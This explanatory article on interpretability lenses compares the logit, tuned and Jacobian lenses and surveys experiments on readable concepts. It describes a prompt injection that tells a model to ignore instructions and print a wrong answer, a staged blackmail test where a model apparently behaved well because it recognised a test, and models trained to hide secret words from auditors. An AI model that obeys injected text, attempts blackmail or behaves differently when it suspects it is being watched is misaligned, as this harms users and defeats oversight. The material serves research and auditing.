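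### The same information in another direction

One reason for these failures is basis drift, in which different layers represent the same concept by different directions. In the toy model with the words "Paris", "London" and "banana", a quarter turn of the final state from (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2) was enough to make the logit lens read "London" instead of "Paris". Multiplying the rotated state by the matrix

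A = [0 1; −1 0]

(rows separated by the semicolon) swaps the two numbers and changes the sign of one, which restores (2, 0.5).

| State given to the unembedding | Paris | London | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 2), rotated | 7% | 90% | 3% |
| (2, 0.5), rotation undone | 81% | 18% | 1% |

A second problem is that the logit lens treats the later blocks' contribution as zero, when its average may be far from zero. In the earlier toy example, later blocks changed (0.5, 0.6) to (2, 0.5) by adding (1.5, −0.1). If they added this same vector to every state, a lens could recover the final prediction exactly by adding it too.

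To look for basis drift in a real model, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together across many texts. Two coordinates with very large variance, which appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison at first. With these removed, the matrices became steadily less similar as the distance between layers grew, and the last layer often differed sharply from those before it. Basis drift would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect, because the covariance also changes when a layer adds new information without moving the old.

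### Training a translator for each layer

The tuned lens corrects for both problems with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector:

p̃_l = softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Belrose and colleagues call the pair (A_l, b_l) the translator for layer l. The matrix can undo rotations and rescale directions, and the vector can supply the average contribution of the later blocks. Training adjusts the translator to minimise

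E[D(p_L ‖ p̃_l)]

where p_L is the model's own final output and E is the average over positions in a collection of text. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, including the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix W_U. Each translator starts as the identity map, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's probabilities, including its mistakes, so it isn't rewarded for being right when the model is wrong. A probe trained to predict the actual next word instead could learn facts about the language that the model never learned.

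Keeping W_U also makes the lens smaller. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix A_l has about 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have about 80 million. Belrose and colleagues trained the translators for only 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, and could finish a full set in under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

### How much the translators help

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so a model that guesses evenly among 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer of the Pythia models and of GPT-NeoX-20B, a larger model built with the same code. It also had much less bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found the same improvement in perplexity in Mamba and RWKV, two families of language models with a residual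 stream but without standard attention. The tuned lens still decoded the input tokens in Mamba's earliest layers, because Mamba, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix to embed and score tokens.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports middle-layer decoding accuracy of 5–8% with the logit lens and 30–36% with a learned linear lens. In one example, where the model had to get from "best" to "worst", the logit lens showed relevant content only at layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens showed it six layers earlier, so the choice of lens can affect how early a computation seems to begin.

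Neighbouring layers need similar corrections. When Belrose and colleagues applied the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to another layer, the loss usually rose only modestly if the two were close. The increase in loss had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the similarity of the layers' covariance matrices, which supports the idea that the translators correct for the drift in covariance between layers.

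Translators can also still work after the model is trained further. A lens trained on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA worked almost as well on Vicuna, a version fine-tuned for chat, as one trained on Vicuna directly. Using the LLaMA lens raised the divergence from Vicuna's final output by at most 0.3 bits per byte on general text and made no significant difference on chat data. Fine-tuning is a small change compared with the formation of a new circuit during grokking, so a lens trained at one checkpoint of a grokking run may not transfer as well to another.

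The type of correction also matters. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used a diagonal tuned lens, which can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them, so it could not undo the rotation in the toy model. In every model tested, the lens's percentage improvement over the uncorrected state tended to be larger in later layers (correlation with depth of at least 0.61). The paper interprets this as the layers' "dialect" growing with depth. But a small improvement in early layers could also mean that they need a rotation, which a diagonal lens can't provide.

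Belrose and colleagues expected the method to extend beyond text. *LatentLens* (2026) tested this on models that take both images and text as input, and found that learned affine maps did not improve on the logit lens at image positions. This may be because the model's output at an image position is a poor training target, since these models usually learn to predict the words that follow an image rather than the next part of the image.

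### Malicious inputs and difficult examples

Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injection, where text from an untrusted source contains instructions that hijack the model. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some followed by an order to ignore the instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each question, they recorded the log-probability of every answer at every layer. They fitted two standard outlier detectors to the records from normal prompts only, then tested them on a mixture of normal and injected prompts.

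The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random injected prompt as more unusual than a random normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5. For each lens, the table shows the score of the better of the two detectors. The last column is a baseline that uses no lens and measures how far the state at the middle layer lies from its usual distribution.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer state |
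|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens detected the attack almost perfectly on five tasks. On four of these, the injection had cut the model's accuracy to 6.5% or less, so the model was clearly obeying it. Detection was poor on SciQ, where accuracy stayed at 63%. The baseline did at least as well on every task except ARC-Challenge, so translating the states into words was mostly unnecessary for detecting the attack. The test used a single attack in which only the wrong answer changed, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would find other attacks.

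Belrose and colleagues also defined the prediction depth of a question as the number of layers after which the tuned lens's top answer stops changing. They compared it with the training step after which Pythia 12B's own top answer stopped changing, using 143 checkpoints. Questions whose answers settled late in training also tended to settle in late layers. The rank correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On QQP, a task of recognising paraphrased questions, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

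This is evidence that the tuned lens measures something about the model that the logit lens misses. It doesn't show that answers learned late need more layers because they were learned late. If two answers to a question are nearly tied, the model's top answer could change often both during training and from layer to layer. The answer it settles on may also be wrong.

### Does the lens read ahead?

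The main objection to the tuned lens is that, because it is trained to match the final output, it may show what later layers will compute instead of what the current layer contains. Barez and colleagues warn that the trained maps may hide intermediate steps in this way.

A tuned lens translator can sometimes predict an answer before the model has computed it, even though the translator is only an affine map. Suppose each prompt asks for the capital or the currency of one of two countries. A middle layer encodes the country and which of the two facts is asked for, and a later MLP looks up the answer. The translator for the middle layer could learn to add 5 to the logits of the two answers that fit the country, and 5 to the logits of the two that fit the question. The correct answer fits both, so its logit would rise by 10.

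| Contents of the state | Paris | London | euro | pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, capital | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| France, currency | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| England, capital | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| England, currency | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The lens would rank the correct answer first in every case, with a probability of 98.7%, before the model had performed any lookup. Training would favour this result because it brings the lens's prediction closer to the model's final output.

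An affine lens cannot reproduce other steps. Suppose the answer is "yes" if two clues agree and "no" if they differ. Leaving normalisation aside, an affine lens gives "yes" a lead over "no" that is a constant plus a separate contribution from each clue. The leads in the two cases where the clues agree must then add up to the same total as the leads in the two cases where they differ. The first total should be positive and the second negative, so no affine lens can get all four cases right. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a related limit, which is that the tuned lens, like the logit lens, gives a low score to an attention head whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it.

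Belrose and colleagues used interventions to test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. They searched for the direction in the state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average. They then removed each direction from the model's own state and measured how much the final output changed.

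At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens while having little effect on the model. Another experiment, in Pythia 160M, tested whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in the same way. It replaced the part of the state that lay along the ten most influential directions with the same part from another text. The lens's response matched the model's more closely in later layers, and the tuned lens matched somewhat better than the logit lens.

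These results are good evidence against one version of the objection, that the lens picks up accidental correlations the model doesn't use, but they don't rule out reading ahead. In the example with the capitals, the direction for France affects the outputs of both the lens and the model, and replacing France with England would change both from "Paris" to "London". The lens would pass both tests even if it gave an answer that the model had not yet retrieved.

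The tuned lens's prediction sometimes differs from the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave three models, BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo, a series of worked examples with wrong answers, followed by a new question. Accuracy with the tuned lens peaked at 40–45% in an early layer and then fell to chance by the final layer, so the lens was not simply reproducing the final answer. But the lens may have learned from ordinary text which answer usually follows from such a hidden state. If so, it would give the right answer here even if the model had not yet computed it.

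A more direct test would be to disable the later block that is thought to retrieve the answer. If the tuned lens gives "Paris" before that block but the model can no longer produce "Paris" without it, the lens probably predicted the answer before the model had retrieved it. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. That evidence comes from the work that introduced the Jacobian lens, an alternative that is not trained to match the final output.

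### A small check on newer models

The choice between the lenses doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied when an explanation of one language model also holds for another. Using BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages, they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how far each deletion shifted the model's preference between "true" and "false". The logit lens let them measure this shift at every layer.

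Chlenski and colleagues compared five models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families in pairs. In roughly the first 55% of the layers, the shifts in one model explained at most about 8% of the variance in the other's. That share then rose sharply, reaching about 40% at the last layer. Poor readouts in the early layers could have produced the same pattern, so they repeated the analysis with tuned lenses trained on separate BoolQ questions. They saw no sign that changing the lens significantly affected their results.

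This is also mild evidence against reading ahead on this task. If the tuned lenses could predict the final answers from early states, early agreement between the models should have moved closer to its final level. But Chlenski and colleagues call the check exploratory. It used only one random seed, 100 test questions and a few layers, and the amount of lens training differed between models.

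## The Jacobian lens and words a model could say later

In the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, an alternative to the tuned lens. It measures how a small change in an intermediate state affects the model's output at the same position or later in the text. They tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model.

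### An average derivative

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes as another changes. A function that takes several numbers and returns several numbers has one derivative for every pairing of an input with an output. The Jacobian is the matrix of all these derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For f(a, b) = (ab, a + b), it is

[b a; 1 1]

At a = 2 and b = 3, the first row is (3, 2), so raising a by 0.01 raises ab by 0.03. At a = 5 and b = 0, the first row is (0, 5), and the same increase in a doesn't change ab. The average of the first row over these two points is (1.5, 3.5).

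In a transformer, the function is everything that happens after layer l. Its inputs are the d numbers of the state at layer l and position t, and its outputs are the d numbers of the final state at position t or at a later position t′. Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data:

J_l = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)], with t′ ≥ t

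This gives one d × d matrix per layer. The lens applies it to the state before the usual final steps:

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix I, this is exactly the logit lens. In the toy model where a quarter turn separated an intermediate state from the final one, the Jacobian is the matrix A that undoes the turn, so the Jacobian lens would correctly read "Paris". (For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues used the states just before the last block as the target, because including that block sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

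Each row of W_U J_l is a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to one vocabulary token. Adding a little of the "spider" direction to a state makes the model more likely, on average across contexts, to produce "spider" at that position or later.

The later positions matter because a model often computes information before using it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model can look up "basketball" at the token "Jordan", where "basketball" would be a strange next word. This example is from Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which he wrote at Anthropic's request. A readout of the next word is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly at "Jordan", but a readout that also counts later words is more likely to.

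### Small changes and fitted lines

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but the two maps can be very different. Suppose a state contains an amount s of "spider", either 0 or 1. The residual stream carries it unchanged to the end, where it adds s to the logit of "spider". A later MLP converts "spider" to its number of legs by adding max(0, 8s − 5) to the logit of "eight". This adds 0 when s = 0 and 3 when s = 1.

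The tuned lens fits a line through these outcomes, so it learns that a spider adds 3 to "eight". The Jacobian lens averages the slope across positions, which is 8 where there is a spider and 0 elsewhere, because the MLP is switched off there. If spiders appear at one position in a hundred, the average is 0.08.

| Word | Added to the model's logits when s = 1 | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
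| spider | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| eight | 3 | 3 | 0.08 |

The tuned lens shows the answer before the MLP has computed it, while the Jacobian lens shows what the state contains. Nanda gives the same explanation in general terms, saying that a tiny nudge is too small to set off the further processing that a concept normally triggers.

Averaging the derivative does not always prevent reading ahead. If the MLP added 3 × s in every context, its slope would be 3 everywhere and both lenses would show "eight" first. The Jacobian lens therefore leaves out later steps only to the extent that they are nonlinear and usually inactive.

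### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on one prompt that requires the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments such as "vah" in the lower 58% of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks, which is the behaviour its critics had warned about.

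Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts. To process each prompt, the model should compute a known intermediate concept that is neither in the prompt nor the next word. The sets covered two-step facts, non-English prompts, arithmetic, rhymes, misspelled words, and passages that hint at an unnamed idea. A lens recovered a concept at k if the concept was among its top k tokens at any layer. They combined the results for different values of k into one score per lens.

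The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and unnamed ideas and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on rhymes and unnamed ideas. In those two sets, the next token was a line break or a full stop, so a lens that tracks the next token was unlikely to recover the rhyme or the idea.

The order reverses when the goal is to match the model's own next-token predictions. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a strength, because the Jacobian lens is not meant to anticipate the output. Which lens is better therefore depends on the purpose, and the tuned lens is still the better choice for finding out when the final answer becomes predictable.

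The comparison also shows that in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the matrix in each tuned lens translator was close to the identity. Almost all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in those layers came from the constant vector. Because that vector is the same for every input, it can correct a general bias towards some tokens but contains no information about a particular prompt.

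Most of the measured gain of the Jacobian lens over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the effect at the same position beat the logit lens only slightly. This suggests that correcting for basis drift, which Gurnee and colleagues emphasise, matters less than including words the model could say later. The scores may understate the value of the correction, though, because a concept counts as recovered if it appears at any layer, so finding it earlier doesn't raise the score. Gurnee and colleagues told Nanda that the same-position version did look better than the logit lens in earlier layers.

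The method needs no labels and only a little text. The Jacobian lens beat both alternatives when fitted on only ten sequences, and using all 1,000 improved it modestly. Nanda's group fitted one to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour, using four prompts and eight GPUs.

### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one word's direction for another's inside the residual stream. Let v_s and v_t be the lens vectors for the original word and its replacement. They find the two coordinates c that describe the part of the state h lying in the plane of these vectors, swap them, and leave everything else in the state alone:

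h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V has v_s and v_t as its columns, and σ swaps the two coordinates. If v_s and v_t were the first two axes of a three-dimensional state, the swap would turn (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2).

In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They repeated this for 14 categories, using replacements that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among the five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

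This result is partly built into the method, because a lens vector is defined as a direction that makes the model more likely to say a word. To test whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the state just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a readable component (its best approximation by a positive combination of 16 lens vectors) and a remainder. The readable component held a median of only 6–7% of the variance.

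They also ran a version in which the model never says the swapped concept. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, swaps put the matching answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For 90 two-step questions, they again derived a vector for the intermediate concept without the lens and split it into two components. The readable component usually held 10–15% of the variance.

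| What Gurnee and colleagues swapped | Category test: replacement in top five | Two-step test: matching answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Readable component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the readable coordinates held fixed | no effect | 6% |

In the category test, they scaled all the changes to the same size, so the size of the change doesn't explain why the remainder failed. The last row suggests that much of the remainder's effect comes from later layers converting it back into readable form. In the two-step test, the remainder alone still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the readable component accounts for most of the effect but isn't the only representation that matters.

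The spider result could also occur if the vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", because the swap might then change the answer directly, without the model doing a second step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which is hard to explain by overlap alone.

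The swaps often fail. Gurnee and colleagues tested them on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. A single swap should change every answer that depends on the concept, so replacing France with China should change the capital, the language and the continent. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were concentrated where the original concept had been weak in the readout, especially with number words.

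A word can also appear in the readout when the model doesn't rely on it for the task at hand. Given a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 had "Spanish" in its readouts at similar rates whatever the task. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "French", the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. The pattern held across eight passages.

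Gurnee and colleagues also argue that these readable directions work like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, a small shared store makes selected information available to many specialised processes in the brain. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), adds that the results do not show whether Claude is conscious. The evidence from the swaps does not depend on the workspace analogy. Nanda finds the analogy the least interesting of the paper's claims and takes no strong view on it.

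### A replication on Qwen

Nanda, who also led the work on modular addition, and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and had to write new test questions to suit a weaker model.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing a reported item by a swap | Weak but positive |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Moderate success |
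| Non-English prompts and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Unnamed ideas | Low scores, but relevant words ranked well above others |
| Two-step facts | Weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold in Qwen, and says the failures may be due to mistakes or the model's lower ability. The two-step result matters more than the others, because it makes plausible again an alternative explanation that the timing test had made unlikely in Claude. If "Paris" is roughly "France" plus a general direction for capitals, a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne could add the two together without a separate step for the country. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included many pairs of this kind. That may be right, but the strongest causal evidence still comes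 only from Anthropic's own models.

Nanda expects the lens to help in safety audits, where researchers look for the reasons behind a model's odd behaviour, mainly by suggesting hypotheses. In one of Anthropic's cases, the lens showed "injection" and "fake" while the model was reading search results that contained a hidden prompt injection. Nanda writes that this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading.

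He is more cautious about using the lens to confirm a hypothesis. Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in a staged scenario designed to elicit it, and the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the material. When the Anthropic researchers removed the directions for such words, the model sometimes attempted blackmail. It may have behaved well before because it recognised a test. But removing a direction also makes the model less likely to write the corresponding word, and that alone may change how it continues.

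### A failure on GPT-2

An independent experimenter found that the Jacobian lens performed worse than the logit lens almost everywhere on GPT-2 models with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The implementation seems sound, since it reproduced the logit lens exactly when J_l was set to the identity, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

The first metric was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. When fitted on 30 sequences, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of the smaller model. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. A second fit on 150 sequences still did worse at every layer. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved the Jacobian lens's average rank from 8,320 to 408, but it still did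 not beat the logit lens at any layer. On the larger model, the experimenter reports that the Jacobian lens did better at one of 23 layers, but the ranks given for that layer are nearly equal, at 221 for the Jacobian lens and 220 for the logit lens.

The second metric was the probability of the words one to five positions further on, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. On the smaller model, the Jacobian lens was worse by 8 to 9 nats (units of natural logarithm) at every distance, so it gave these words at least about 3,000 times less probability. On the larger model, the deficit grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the farthest. The deficit was smaller in the larger model at all five distances, although the experimenter describes the gap as widening with model size.

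The Jacobian lens won at 7 of the 11 layers when it kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, but this apparent success was an artefact. The lens produced only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often right, so a lens can score well on such a metric without reading anything from the state.

The result on the first metric is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues, who also found the Jacobian lens worst at next-token agreement in Sonnet 4.5. The failure on the second metric is more serious because that metric concerns words that come later. However, the words that follow in a text depend heavily on what the model reads in between, and the experiment did not test for a known intermediate concept or change any internal state. GPT-2 is also the model on which the logit lens works unusually well, so there was little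 basis drift to correct.

These experiments can refute the claim that the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens in every transformer and for every purpose. They can't show whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps that a large model computes but doesn't output, because GPT-2 may not compute such steps. A fairer test on GPT-2 would check which lens gives a higher rank to an intermediate result that a small model probably does compute, such as the correct spelling of a misspelled word.

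Lens vectors can be meaningful even in small models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, the smallest barely larger than the bigger GPT-2. In 18 of them, adding a word's lens vector about halfway through the network made that word the top choice among 1,500 candidates for 92–100% of the words tested. In Qwen3-8B, this worked for only 52% of words at that depth, but for 98.7% when the vector was added 73% of the way through. These results show that the vectors can push a model towards a word, which is easier than using them to read a state correctly.

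*J-Space* (2026) gives an example from a fairly small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layers 22 to 24. This result comes from a single prompt. Lin and Chanin (2026), who run a public demonstration of the lens, report in *Welcome to the J-Space* that interventions could easily push smaller models too hard and that they had to make swaps in fewer layers.

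### Single words and noisy layers

The lens can only identify concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that the two belong together. Qwen's tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, and Nanda's group found that the lens showed ones meaning "what does it mean" at ambiguous sentences, such as crossword clues and puns. Pushing the model away from these tokens made it miss puns more often. A model with an English vocabulary could have a similar state that the lens never shows, because no single token names it.

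A list of words also leaves out how the words relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" in one readout could belong to one thought about a spider's legs or to separate thoughts.

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones turn into predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

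*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* suggests that the Jacobian lens is at least partly to blame. The R-lens changes how derivatives pass back through the network, for example by treating the divisor in each normalisation as a constant, so that fewer errors build up over many layers. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only at layer 14. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens direction did. This suggests that the models use the R-lens direction, and that the early "Japan" is more than an association with sushi. In the smallest models, the R-lens readouts were no better than those of the Jacobian lens.

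Nobody has measured how often the lens gives a false positive, a word that looks relevant but plays no part in the computation. Nanda expects many, both from errors in the average and from people reading too much into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues report readouts they could not interpret, and do not know whether those are noise.

A model can also use information that is missing from the readout, so an auditor can't conclude from its absence that the model isn't using it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length, and then the same swap changed its answer from 46 to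 65.

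## What a readable word shows

Information inside a model can be present, readable or used. It is present if some method can recover it from the model's internal state. It is readable through a particular lens if that lens ranks the corresponding word highly. The model uses it for a task if changing it changes the output. Information can meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, Sonnet 4.5 kept track of its line lengths although almost no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens.

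Internal states contain far more than the current answer needs. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They trained probes to recover other facts about each image. In computer-generated scenes of simple solids, probes on the residual stream recovered almost everything, including the colours and number of the background objects. Only the position of the queried object was hard to recover.

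Some of this information reached the output scores. The logits of "Yes" and "No" mostly reflected things that could change the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the top logits could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. Tuned lens scores collected across the layers generally revealed more about background objects than the same number of final logits did, but the two revealed similar amounts about the sphere. The probes don't show that the model used any of this information, and the model may not have needed the sphere's material to answer "Yes".

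### A secret word

Researchers can check a lens more easily when they have chosen the hidden content themselves. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to play a guessing game. In each copy's training conversations, the assistant gave hints about one secret word, such as "moon". The word itself appeared nowhere in the training data or the prompts, so the model had to infer it from the hints.

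When these models gave hints, the logit lens often assigned the secret word a high probability in the middle-to-late layers. In one model, the probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30–37 of 42. The peaks often came at predictable tokens, such as a single quotation mark, "a" or "the". Cywiński and colleagues averaged each token's probability at layer 32 over the whole response, excluded every token the model had written, and used the most probable remaining token as the lens's guess.

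They compared this with methods that only use the model's text:

| Method | Models whose word it found within ten attempts | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Starting the model's reply with a phrase such as "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
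| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |

A random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right, so the word was clearly readable in many of the models. But the hints were a better source of the word than the lens. The lens results in the last row are also based on five guesses per attempt, while the text-based methods had one.

Later that year, in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained new models to hide a word, and others to hide the user's gender while giving advice that depended on it. They gave the lens readings to an auditor, a smaller language model that had to name the secret. In an earlier draft, they had used too little unrelated training data, which biased the models' activations towards their secrets and made the lens "unrealistically effective". For the final version, they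 added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material. The first 20 models seem to have been trained only on the guessing game, so their lens results may also be too favourable.

This table shows how often the auditor was right. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

| What the auditor received | Word, after a request for a hint | Word, after a demand to reveal it | Gender, after a direct question |
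|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 42.1% | 1.1% | 50.5% |
| Conversation and logit lens tokens | 84.0% | 4.1% | 66.2% |
| Conversation and autoencoder descriptions | 62.4% | 1.4% | 87.0% |
| Conversation and a reply that the auditor had started | not tested | 4.3% | 95.5% |
| Conversation and a user's message written by the model | not tested | 7.2% | 97.7% |

The lens doubled the auditor's success when the model gave hints, but the secret word was not necessarily at the top of the readout. The auditor received the top 100 tokens and could use the hints to choose among them. A list of words doesn't help by itself, since the auditor's success fell to 19.4% when the tokens came from the original Gemma model, which had no secret.

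When asked to reveal the word, the models usually refused, and the logit lens helped little. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without accessing the secret word, so the word is often absent from its internal states. The model's weights still contain what it needs to give hints about the word. A readout that doesn't show the secret is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned it.

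The results also depend on the choice of readout. In a third test, Llama 3.3 70B had to follow an instruction encoded in the prompt without revealing it, and the auditor's guesses received a similarity score from 0 to 100. On ordinary prompts, adding logit lens tokens lowered the average score from 23.7 to 18.5. When the state was compared with the token embeddings instead, the average rose to 48.8. The logit lens reads out a next word, whereas the embeddings may be better at showing a concept active at the current position.

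These results show that a secret can be readable, but not that the model's hints depend on the direction the lens detects. To test that, researchers could remove the direction for "moon" and check whether the hints still described the moon.

### English words during Chinese tasks

A readable word may also not mean what it appears to mean. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. For "fleur" ("flower"), the correct answer was 花. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a word or fill in a missing one.

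"Do Llamas Work in English?" uses 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. The probabilities of a word such as 花 and its translation, "flower", can therefore be read directly from the logit lens at each layer. The study avoids the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output. If an intermediate state corresponded to "flower", that training could lead the lens to show 花 instead.

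On the translation and fill-in tasks, neither word had a noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. English then rose sharply, and Chinese overtook it only near the end. In the 80-layer model, the translation task had three stages:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

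The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits. In the first 40 layers, the lens's output was close to a uniform guess and so gave little information. English also came first in German, French and Russian, even when the model only had to repeat a word. When it repeated Chinese words, Chinese rose alongside English.

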